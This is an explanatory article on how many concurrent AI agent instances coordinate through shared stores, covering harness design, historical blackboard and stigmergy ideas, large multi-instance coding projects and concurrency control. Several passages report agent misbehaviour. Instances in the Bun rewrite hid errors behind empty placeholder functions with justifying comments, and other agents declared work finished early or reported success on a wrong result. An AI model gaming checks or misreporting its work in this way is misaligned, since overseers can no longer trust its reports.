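# Shared persistent state among many concurrent instances of an AI agent

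## What is shared persistent state, and what does an agent instance lose when it stops?

Shared persistent state is information that several running copies of an AI agent can read and change, and that remains after any of those copies stops. A folder of program code is a common example, but it could also be a database of notes or a list of outstanding jobs. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) together with software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or editing files. An operator can run many copies of one agent at the same time on a project that takes far longer than any single copy lasts, with later copies continuing from the work that earlier ones saved.

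### Instances, runs and harnesses

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Ordinary use does not change them, so an operator can start one copy or a thousand from the same weights, all with the same initial abilities. Each running copy is an *instance*. Instances differ in their *context*, the text each can currently take into account. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the AI company's Claude-based programming agent, this text includes every message in the conversation, every file the agent reads and the output of every command. Anthropic also counts the agent's instructions and tools as part of the context. The space is limited and fills quickly, and the model performs worse as it fills.

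The model only turns text into text. Ordinary software, called the *harness*, sends the context to the model and receives a reply. If the reply asks to use a tool, such as one that runs a program's tests, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as this loop, but in wider use the word also covers the software that starts instances, gives them their first instructions and restarts them. Builders tend to design harnesses around the weaknesses of particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic made the harness clear the context from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets were unnecessary.

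A *run*, which many engineers call a session, is the lifetime of one instance. It ends when the instance finishes its task, uses up its budget of time or text, or crashes, and the context is then lost. The weights remain, but the run didn't change them, so they contain no record of what the instance did. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

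How much an agent instance loses in a crash depends on where its state was stored. Anthropic at first kept each hosted agent's harness, working files and event log in one container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a small separate computer. As Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* puts it, "when the container dies, the run dies with it". The company then moved the log outside the container, so if a harness crashes now, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last recorded event.

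An instance can also lose knowledge while it is running. When a context grows too long, many harnesses replace it with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. Anthropic points out that it is hard to predict which details later steps will need, and that the harness can recover the discarded text only if it stored a copy.

### Three tests for a shared store

A *shared store* is any place outside the instances that more than one of them can write to and that persists after their runs end. The instances can run at the same time or one after another. A notebook that each run inherits from the previous one has several writers, even if only one instance runs at a time.

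| Place | Outside the instances? | More than one can write? | Outlives their runs? | Shared store? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git repository on a server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searchable memory store | Yes | Yes, if instances have access to the same one | Yes | Yes |
| Task queue on disk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Message board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package cache | Yes | Only if instances can add to it | Yes | Depends on permissions |
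| Private scratchpad | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Direct message, not stored | Only in transit | No | No | No |

Git, a widely used version-control system, records changes to a set of files and lets several people or programs merge their changes into a common copy, which is the store. When Anthropic had a team of Claude instances write a compiler through one repository, each instance worked on a local copy in its own container and then pushed its changes to the common one. Other instances could not see work it had not yet pushed, just as they could not see its context.

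A *memory store* holds notes or facts that instances search for information relevant to their task. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues memory commands and the developer's software carries them out on files, a database or cloud storage. The developer therefore also decides whether instances share one store or each have a private one, such as a separate folder. A *task queue* is a list of work items that instances claim, complete and add to. A *message board* is a store that instances use mainly to write to each other, whether or not the operator intended it, as with the board that supposedly isolated agents found in July 2026.

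A package cache can pass these tests even though it is built to deliver files, because the tests don't depend on what a place is for. The cache is a server that keeps copies of software libraries so that machines on a network don't have to download them from the internet again. An instance that can upload a package can put any text in the package's name or files, and an instance that lists the contents a day later can read that text. If only the operator can add packages, the cache fails the test of several writers.

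A private scratchpad, such as a temporary file in one instance's container, helps that instance think and disappears with the container. A direct message that isn't stored passes from one context into another and is lost when the recipient stops. Whether an inbox counts as shared persistent state depends on how it is stored. Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude*, a programming example, gives every agent a list as an inbox. If the list exists only in the running program's memory, it disappears when the program ends, but if the program saves it to a disk where later instances can read and add to it, it becomes a message board. The event log of Anthropic's hosted agents survives a crash, but only the harness writes to it, so it is persistent but not shared among instances.

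### One fact, with and without a store

Suppose instance A is repairing a program's invoicing code, and one test fails. After forty minutes, A works out that the code is right and the test is broken because it compares each invoice with a date hard-coded a year ago. A's budget runs out before it can fix the test, and an hour later the harness starts instance B on the same job.

Without a store, B has A's weights, A's original instructions and the same failing test, but no record of what A did in those forty minutes. B will probably repeat much of A's work, though not exactly, since models usually choose their words partly at random and two instances can diverge after a sentence. B may also do worse than A, because if it trusts the test, it will change the correct program until the test passes.

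If the two instances share a notes file in the repository, then before A stops, it writes down the name of the test, why it fails, which line has the old date, and that nobody has fixed it. B's instructions include reading this file first, so the entry enters B's context. B checks the entry against the test's code and corrects the date a few minutes later.

Only a few lines of text have passed from A to B. The other files A opened and the explanations it ruled out are still lost, unless A wrote those down too. The transfer worked only because A wrote the note before its budget ran out, B looked for it, and the note was correct. A mistaken note might have misled B from the start.

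### Shared state beside other ways of coordinating

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares several designs for systems of agents. The designs differ mainly in the path information takes from one agent to another.

In the orchestrator-subagent pattern, a lead agent divides a task, starts subagents to work on parts of it and combines their results. In Anthropic's example of reviewing a proposed code change, one subagent checks security, another checks test coverage and another checks the program's architecture. Each subagent stops once it has reported. Subagents share findings only through the lead agent, so if the security check finds a flaw that matters to the architecture check, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Critical details often go missing after several such relays.

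Agent teams keep their workers alive across assignments, so each worker retains what it has learned. A coordinator starts the workers, and they claim tasks from a shared queue. This suits migrating a large codebase to a new framework, where each worker can take one service and become familiar with it. However, the workers cannot easily share findings as they work, and two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file.

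A message bus replaces direct assignment with topics. Agents publish events, and a router delivers each event to the agents that have subscribed to its topic. In a system that handles security alerts, an operator can add an agent for a new kind of threat without changing how the others are connected. However, a cascade of events is hard to trace afterwards, and if the router drops an event, it fails silently.

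In the shared-state pattern, agents read the store, act on what they find and write their results back, with no go-between. In Anthropic's example, a research agent reading academic papers finds an important researcher, and another agent reading industry reports can see this immediately and look into that researcher's company. But without a go-between, two agents may follow up the same lead, or keep responding to each other's entries without making progress. Locks and version checks deal with duplicated work and clashing writes. Anthropic regards the endless exchanges as the harder problem and recommends an explicit stopping rule: a time limit, a set number of rounds without new findings, or one agent whose job is to decide when the store holds a good enough answer.

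Anthropic lists as an advantage of shared state that one agent can fail without halting the others, whereas the failure of a coordinator or router stops everything. This is true of the agents, but they all depend on the store, so an operator who keeps only one copy of it still has a single point of failure. The patterns also overlap more than the comparison suggests. An agent team has a shared queue and often a shared body of code, and both can pass the three tests above. The shared-state pattern differs in that agents also share their findings through the store.

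The guide gives examples of its patterns but no measurements, so it is a better source on how the designs work than on which performs best. Anthropic suggests that most users start with an orchestrator and notes that working systems often mix the patterns. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, cautioned that people often use several agents where one would do better.

### Blackboards, tuple spaces and stigmergy

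Coordination through a common store is much older than language models. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* traces one line of it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed at Carnegie-Mellon University between 1971 and 1976. Its builders had to combine different kinds of knowledge, about sounds, syllables, words and grammar, each of them prone to error. They put each kind in a separate program, called a "knowledge source". As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), these programs communicated through a global database, the blackboard, instead of calling each other directly. One program wrote possible syllables on the blackboard. Each new syllable triggered another program, which proposed words containing it, and any new entry triggered a third, which rated how credible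 the entry was.

Hearsay-II closely resembles the shared-state pattern but differs in two ways. It had a central scheduler, which estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one first to keep the number of possible actions from exploding. Persistence also mattered less. In the example Erman and colleagues work through, the blackboard entries concern one spoken question lasting 2.25 seconds.

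David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, dealt with time explicitly. Gelernter, in *Generative Communication in Linda* (1985), proposed a programming language in which processes communicate through a "tuple space". A tuple is an ordered list of values, and the language has three operations on the space:

- *out* adds a tuple, and the process that added it carries on at once.
- *in* withdraws a tuple that matches a given pattern, or waits until there is one.
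- *read* copies the values of a matching tuple and leaves it where it is.

*Linda in Context* (Carriero, 1989) describes a process as making a tuple and setting it "adrift", without naming a receiver. In the example of the broken test, A would execute out("broken", "invoice_date"), and B would execute read("broken", t), where t stands for any test name. B would receive "invoice_date", and the tuple would stay available to other instances. To claim a task, a worker would instead use *in*, which withdraws the tuple. If two workers try to withdraw the same task, exactly one of them gets it.

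The property that matters most for agents whose runs do not overlap is what Gelernter called "time uncoupling". One process can finish before the process that will receive its tuple has been loaded. In principle, an unclaimed tuple stays in the space forever. In practice, he expected the system to clear a program's tuples once all its processes had ended, unless the programmer specified otherwise.

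The third idea comes from zoology. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999) describes a paradox that observers of social insects had long faced: a colony's work looks well coordinated, yet each insect seems to pay little attention to its nestmates. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé offered an explanation based on how termites rebuild their nests. A particular arrangement of building material stimulates a termite to add more, which changes the arrangement and stimulates the next action, by the same termite or another. Grassé named this *stigmergy*, from the Greek words for a goad and for work. In the translation that Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish give in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, the worker "does not direct his work, but is guided by it".

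According to Holland and Melhuish, stigmergy requires that agents can change their surroundings locally and that the changes last long enough to affect later behaviour. They also explain why it suits large groups of identical agents. A solitary insect may carry out a sequence of movements using an internal state that each movement sets for the next. If an external cue is enough to trigger each step, that state is unnecessary, and a different individual can perform each step. Instances of one model fit this description well because they share their weights and a new instance begins with no record of the previous step. Heylighen, in *Stigmergy*, adds that a trace both records the work done and prompts the work that remains, and that whoever finds it need not know who made it or why.

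Dependence on traces can cause errors, as in a 1978 experiment by Smith that Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over the entrance to its nest in five stages, and the completed form of each stage triggers the next. After the wasp finished the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel. The hole resembled the nest entrance that normally triggers construction. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first.

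## How can instances that last hours complete a project that lasts weeks?

A project can outlast its instances if each one leaves the store in a condition from which the next can continue. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts. In Anthropic's design, the first instance turns the user's request into a list of features, a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository. Every later run follows one procedure, which AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, also describes:

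1. The instance finds the project's folder and reads the goal and the progress notes.
2. It runs the setup script and a quick check that the program still works.
3. It picks exactly one feature whose tests fail.
4. It writes the feature and tests it.
5. It records the result, saves its changes to the repository and stops.
6. The harness starts the next instance, which begins at step 1.

Anthropic settled on this after seeing how Claude Opus 4.5 fails when given only a broad request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Some instances tried to build the whole site in one run, ran out of context and left a half-written feature with no notes, so the next instance had to guess what had happened. Later, an instance would see that several features worked and declare the job done. The feature list addresses both problems. For the claude.ai clone, it had over 200 entries, all marked as failing at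 the start, so a new instance could see how much remained and take one entry at a time.

A handoff between two agents in July 2026, which a later section examines, also went through written records.

### What the store must contain

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes the records of one project. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. One file held the goal, which was to match the features of CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, and agree with its main results to within 0.1%. The agent kept this file in its context and could edit it, so a mistaken edit could misdirect every later run.

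A second file held the current status, completed tasks, known limitations and accuracy at key points. It also listed failed approaches and why they failed. In one example, a numerical method failed on a set of equations, so the agent switched to another method. Mishra-Sharma warns that without such entries, later sessions will try the same failed approaches again. The agent also had instructions to save its work to the repository after every meaningful step, so that a run that hit its time limit would lose only its latest changes.

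Notes contain what earlier instances believed, which may be wrong. A test lets a new instance check the work directly, and it can catch a bad change even if nobody remembers why the old code was right. The test must be good, however. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent compared its program with CLASS at only one set of physical parameters, so it could miss errors at other values.

Some tests cannot check the whole goal, even in principle. For example, the programming language Lean lets a computer verify mathematical proofs. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) notes that Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement it proves is the one in the textbook. An agent could pass the test by proving an easier statement, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with those in the book.

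Instances also sometimes stop early. Mishra-Sharma gives the example of an agent that suggests, "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?" A common remedy is the "Ralph loop". When an agent claims to have finished, the harness asks whether it really has and sends it back to work. In Mishra-Sharma's example, the harness repeats this up to 20 times, until the agent says it has reached the target accuracy. The loop still relies on the agent's own judgement unless the harness also runs the test.

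### Ought's relay experiments

People tried working this way before language models could. In November 2017 Buck Shlegeris, writing as bshlgrs (2017), proposed a game called "relay programming". Each player works on a hard programming problem for ten minutes and then passes notes to a fresh player, until someone solves it. Shlegeris imagined the players keeping a stack of tasks at the top of their notes, such as investigating one approach and summarising how promising it was. He also asked how the slowdown would depend on turn length, since ten-second turns seemed impossible to him and two-week turns much easier.

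Ought, a research organisation studying whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, ran the game from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. Each player received a shared document and a code editor containing the work so far. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Ought (2018) had earlier reported 98 users and about 47 hours, with the same four solutions.

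This is weaker evidence against relays than it looks. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and the relays' time works out to an average of only 72 minutes per problem. Many relays stopped before a lone player was certain to have finished. Ought did not rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

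In the longest relay, 41 players worked on one problem and made substantial progress, but a single wrong line of code remained until the end. Ten minutes was too short for a newcomer to understand the program and find the error. In a comment on the post, one player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

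Ought found that it seemed to help when players prepared the notes for the next player, wrote tests for parts of the problem, and kept a task list that marked good next steps. Agent builders later adopted much the same methods. Instances of one model have some advantages over Ought's volunteers, who differed widely in skill. Shlegeris expected a relay to be much slower if the previous programmer had a very different style, but instances with the same weights tend to write code in similar ways.

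### Sixteen instances write a compiler

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic published the results of a much larger relay. Ars Technica reported them the next day in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can execute. Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

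Nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks produced about 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000. Sixteen instances running for the full two weeks (336 hours) would have run for 5,376 hours in total, so the average session lasted at most about 2.7 hours. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and individual sessions could have been much longer or shorter. On average, a session cost about $10 and contributed about 50 lines to the final program.

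The harness was a short script that ran sessions in an endless loop, starting each with the same instructions when the previous one ended. Claude's instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. One instance accidentally stopped its own loop by killing the process that ran it.

To avoid duplicated work, the instances claimed tasks through files in a folder named current_tasks. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a simplified version of the Git commands. The procedure works like this:

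1. **Claim.** An instance chooses a task and writes a file such as current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt. It pushes this file to the common repository. If another instance has already claimed the task, Git detects the conflict and the newcomer has to pick a different one.
2. **Merge.** The instance does the work in its own copy of the code, then pulls the other instances' changes and combines them with its own. Conflicts were frequent, and Claude resolved them itself.
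3. **Push.** It sends the combined code to the common repository.
4. **Release.** It deletes the claim file. The run ends, and the loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

The claim works as a lock only if both instances give the task the same filename. If one writes parse_if_statement.txt and the other if_parser.txt, Git reports no conflict. An instance that crashes before the last step can also leave its claim behind. Locks failed altogether at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, as the next section explains.

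No instance directed the others, and they could communicate only through the repository. Most took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and an instance stuck on a bug often kept a document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Carlini gave some instances special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or maintaining the documentation.

Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the rest of the instances' surroundings. Each new instance spent significant time orienting itself, so he told them to keep extensive progress files. To save context, he made the tests print only a few lines and write the details to a log that an instance could search. Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each instance kept the same sample from run to run, so it could notice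 when a change broke something. The samples differed between instances so that together they covered all the files. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop such changes.

### The kernel bug that stopped all sixteen

Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each instance could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, the instances moved on to compiling different small open-source programs. The Linux kernel was harder because it was one large test. All 16 instances hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes.

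Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. A new test harness compiled a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. If one of 1,000 files triggers the bug, an instance that halves the set of possible files each round can find that file in ten rounds.

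Different instances now worked on different files and found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the instances also needed tests to find these pairs. Eventually Claude's compiler could compile every file.

The finished compiler built a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor: x86, ARM and RISC-V. It also compiled programs such as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It still had serious limitations:

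- On x86, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes where Linux allows 32, so it called GCC for this part.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- It could not compile every project, and so could not replace an ordinary compiler.
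- Its output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations turned off.
- The Rust code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without full success, as new features and fixes kept breaking existing ones.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects some of the objections, including one critic's point that the model had trained on the same kind of code it was asked to write. The instances had no internet access, but the model could already have learned much of what it needed in training. This objection matters for judging how hard the task was, but less for continuity, since the training could not have covered what earlier sessions did.

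Another critic made the more relevant point that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the kernel bug. Unlike the instances, Carlini remembered the project from one day to the next, and he changed the harness whenever they got stuck. The experiment therefore shows that notes and tests can keep most of the work going across 2,000 sessions, with a person stepping in when they are not enough.

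### How long must such a project take?

Suppose a project needs W hours of work and N instances can work at once. Even if they share the work perfectly, they need at least W/N hours. The project also needs at least C hours, where C is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, because no instance can start a step before the one it depends on is finished. The elapsed time T therefore has a lower bound:

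T ≥ max(W/N, C)

For example, a project with 1,600 hours of work, whose longest chain of dependent tasks takes 40 hours, needs at least 100 hours with 16 instances and at least 40 hours with 40 instances. Using more than 40 instances cannot reduce the minimum below 40 hours.

Every run also spends time on orientation, which *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) defines as everything an agent does before it first writes to a file. If a run lasts R hours and orientation takes h of them, R − h hours remain for work. N concurrent instances therefore need at least (W/N) × R/(R − h) hours to finish W hours of work.

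Suppose, for illustration, that orientation took 20 minutes of each 2.7-hour compiler session. The work would take about 14% longer than it would without orientation. In 40-minute sessions, the same 20 minutes would double the time. If orientation filled every session, the project would make no progress, however many sessions it had. Orientation can also take longer as the notes grow, so it may be worth spending a whole session on shortening them.

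Researchers have measured this overhead only indirectly. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) found that actions recurring in at least half of a repository's tasks accounted for 12–28% of the data that agents exchanged with their tools. Some of this repetition is necessary, such as rerunning tests after a change, and the share of data may differ from the share of time. The amount of exploration also varies by model. In *CrossSWE* (2026), which tested agents on changes across several repositories, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to begin editing earlier than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, which spent more steps exploring.

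The bound explains why running 16 instances didn't speed up work on the kernel. They all had the same next step, so the project advanced about as fast as one instance could fix each bug in turn. Comparing against GCC let them work on later bugs before the earlier ones were fixed, which shortened the chain of dependent steps. Mishra-Sharma's cosmology program was harder to divide, because a small error in an early calculation affects everything after it. He thought a single agent working in sequence, with subagents when needed, might suit it better. The program came within 1% of CLASS in a few days, but it wasn't accurate enough in every case for production use.

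*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tests a related formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, N workers can do the whole job at most 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one. With 90% of the work parallel, 16 instances are at most 6.4 times as fast. Teams of language models sped up most when the subtasks were independent and hardly at all when each depended on the one before. Even on highly parallel tasks they fell well short of the limit, which is unsurprising because the formula doesn't account for duplicated work, waiting or merge conflicts.

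### A textbook and a million lines of Rust

Two later projects used many more instances. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running Claude 4.5 Opus translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude instances translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

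| | C compiler | Textbook | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks | One week | 11 days |
| Instances | 16 at once, nearly 2,000 runs | About 30,000 in total | About 64 at once at the peak |
| Result | About 100,000 lines of Rust | About 130,000 lines of Lean | About 1 million lines added |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $100,000 | About $165,000 |
| Main source of tasks | Failing tests | Missing proofs and issue files | Files to translate, then errors and failing tests |
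| Main check | Test suites and GCC | Lean and two reviewers | Bun's existing tests and at least two reviewers |

For the textbook, some agents wrote a chapter's definitions and theorem statements and left a marker that Lean recognises in place of each proof, so the code showed which proofs were unfinished. Other agents filled them in. A folder of short text files listed further problems, such as a definition that needed replacing, and any agent could add to it. One reviewer compared each change with the book, because Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original, and another reviewed the quality of the code.

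By the end, all 340 chosen theorems and definitions were in place, and the theorems were proved. But agents also wrote a lot of unnecessary material, which they cleaned up after the researchers changed their instructions. Some agents were assigned to track progress on the 340 targets, to keep the project from drifting into side issues.

The slowest point was the queue for merging changes into the common code, which handled one change at a time. By the time a change reached the front, the code was often different, so an agent had to revise the change and queue again. The queue added a chain of dependent steps to the time bound, and more agents could only lengthen that chain.

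For a rough comparison, *Agent Hunt* (2026) describes a topology project that relied largely on a single agent. It was still unfinished two months after its main launch, with more than 350,000 lines written. The topology and textbook projects used different books, so the comparison does not show how much of the textbook project's speed came from parallel work.

Bun's agents began with 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Before they translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions into a guide. Other instances went through the program's data structures and recorded in a table how long each piece of memory must last. Every later instance could use these two files instead of working out the rules again and perhaps reaching a different answer. Sumner tested the process on three files before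 starting on the rest.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. Several instances shared one working copy of the repository, and one used a Git command that sets aside uncommitted changes, including those made by other instances. Another restored set-aside changes, and a further command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner banned these commands. A separate copy for each instance would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the instances into four groups of 16 and gave each group its own copy.

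The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation alone took about two days, and none of the new code worked yet. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness sorted by component and file into a task list and divided among 64 instances. Some instances made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty placeholders and adding long comments to justify it. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the practice stopped within a few hours.

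Once the program could run, the failing tests became the task list. Bun's tests, which contained more than a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript. Neither the old nor the new version was written in that language, so the same tests could check both. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. Willison (2026) later found signs of the unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had started shipping it.

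Sumner, an interested party, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but no one tested this. He also supervised the instances, spending most of the 11 days reading their output and correcting their instructions.

The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (features that worked before and then broke), all since fixed. In one case, an instance copied a line that both checked a condition and updated a list. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust ran it only in the developers' version, so the list was no longer updated in the version for users.

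## How do many instances write to the same files without undoing each other's work?

An instance usually changes a shared file by reading it, thinking about it and saving a new version. This goes wrong if another instance saves a change in the meantime. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a file called utils.py, in which instance A wants to speed up one function and instance B wants to fix a bug in another. Suppose the file is at version 7:

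1. A reads version 7.
2. B reads version 7.
3. A saves the whole file with its faster function, which makes version 8.
4. B saves the whole file with its bug fix, which makes version 9. B started from version 7, so version 9 contains the old, slow function.

Programmers call this a *lost update*. Neither instance saw an error, and both will report success.

Ordinary programs can lose updates too, but agents leave much more time for it to happen. Yang and colleagues point out that a simple tool call takes milliseconds, while a model may think for minutes between reading and writing. Suppose each of the other instances has a 5% chance of changing the same file during this time. If n instances act independently, the chance that at least one of the others changes it is 1 − 0.95^(n−1), which is 5% with two instances, 62% with 20 and over 99% with 100.

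*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces a lost update, in which one write overwrites another, in deer-flow, an agent application released by ByteDance. According to *S-Bus* (2026), three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent owns a piece of shared text.

### Locks, leases and version checks

A *lock* prevents the lost update by making B wait until A has finished. A takes the lock on utils.py before reading the file. When A has saved version 8 and released the lock, B takes it, reads version 8 and saves a version 9 that contains both changes. The lock has to cover reading as well as writing, because if B read version 7 early and waited only to save, it would still erase A's work.

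B has to wait while A holds the lock, even if A is only thinking. If A crashes before releasing the lock, B waits forever. The task-claim files in the compiler project have the same weakness. Two locks can also cause a deadlock. If A holds utils.py and needs main.py, while B holds main.py and needs utils.py, neither can continue until something forces one of them to release its lock.

A *lease* is a lock that expires. If a lease lasts ten minutes and A crashes after one, B waits nine more minutes instead of forever. But suppose A is still running and thinks for 12 minutes without renewing its lease. After ten minutes, B takes over the lease and reads version 7. Two minutes later, A saves version 8 even though its lease has expired, and B then overwrites it with changes based on version 7. The store can prevent this by numbering the leases and rejecting any write with an old number, though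 A's work is then wasted. A short lease will often expire while an instance is thinking, and a long one makes the others wait longer after a crash. The harness can ease this problem by renewing the lease while the instance is running.

*Optimistic concurrency control* lets everyone read at once and checks for changes only when someone writes:

1. A and B both read version 7.
2. A submits its change, marked as based on version 7. The store is still at version 7, so it accepts the change and moves to version 8.
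3. B submits its change, also marked as based on version 7. The store is now at version 8, so it rejects the change.
4. B reads version 8, adds its bug fix to that and submits again.

The store must compare the versions and save the file in one indivisible step, or another write could happen between the two. With this method, instances don't wait for each other, and a crashed instance leaves no lock behind. The drawback is repeated work, and a long task is more likely to fail the check than a short one because the file has more time to change. If a file changes often, an instance could fail repeatedly.

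Git applies a similar check to a whole repository. It rejects a push if the shared branch contains changes that the sender doesn't have, and the sender then has to merge them. If A and B changed separate parts of the file, Git can usually combine their work automatically. But Git only compares text. In another example from Yang and colleagues, A writes code in main.py that calls a function f_A, while B renames that function to func_A in utils.py. The edits are in different files, so Git reports no conflict, but the program no longer works. A acted on a *stale read*, which is information that went out of date after A read it but before A used it. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four levels at which changes can interfere: the text, the syntax, the build and the program's behaviour. To find problems beyond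 the text level, someone has to build the merged program and test it.

Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a system that gives each coding agent its own working copy and checks the changes when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. Several agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, which was worse than the single agent.

### What the methods cost

Separate files don't remove the problem either. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test on a live computer cluster. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty software image and repair it. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy (a canary) of one service, geo, using the same image as the original. A listed the services before the canary existed. B then read geo's image, which was still faulty, and built the canary from it. Two seconds later, A repaired geo. Both agents reported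 success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the right image.

The two agents never wrote to the same object, so dividing the services between them would not have helped. Each relied on something it had read, which the other then changed.

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks, including this one, under several methods, with ten trials of each:

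| Method | Average speed, compared with one agent after the other | Time for the canary pair | Result over the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1× | 50.2 seconds | The standard for comparison |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 seconds, wrong result | 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | 53.1 seconds | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 63.7 seconds | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
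| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 seconds | Correctness about 5% below the standard, 1.15 times the tokens |

(A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and the usual unit for measuring a model's use.)

Agents tend to read widely before they start, which makes both classical methods inefficient. With locks, each agent locked many things for reading and then needed to change something the other had locked. With optimistic control, B had surveyed the cluster early, so every repair A made counted as a conflict, and B had to discard about 32 seconds of work and start again.

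Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead notifies an agent when something it has read has changed and lets the agent judge whether that matters. In the canary test, B saw that only the image was affected and corrected it without rebuilding the rest. In five of 100 trials, an agent wrongly judged a notice irrelevant. The system must also be able to undo a write that lands in the wrong order. It cannot undo an email or a payment, so it holds those back until agents earlier in the agreed order have finished.

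These pairs are close to the worst case because the researchers designed each one to clash. Khan measured lower costs on other tasks. A form of optimistic control added about 8% to the tokens on one workload, while locks raised the cost to at most 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude. How often agents clash probably matters more than the choice of method. In Khan's tests, agents worked from stale data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload, and Khan designed the workloads at the two extremes.

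A version check also works only if the store has a record of what an agent relied on. An agent may rely on a fact it read an hour ago that is still in its context, without sending the store a new request. *S-Bus* tries to use each agent's requests to reconstruct what it has read, but Lyu and colleagues note that this method missed 74% of the reads in one of *S-Bus*'s coding workloads.

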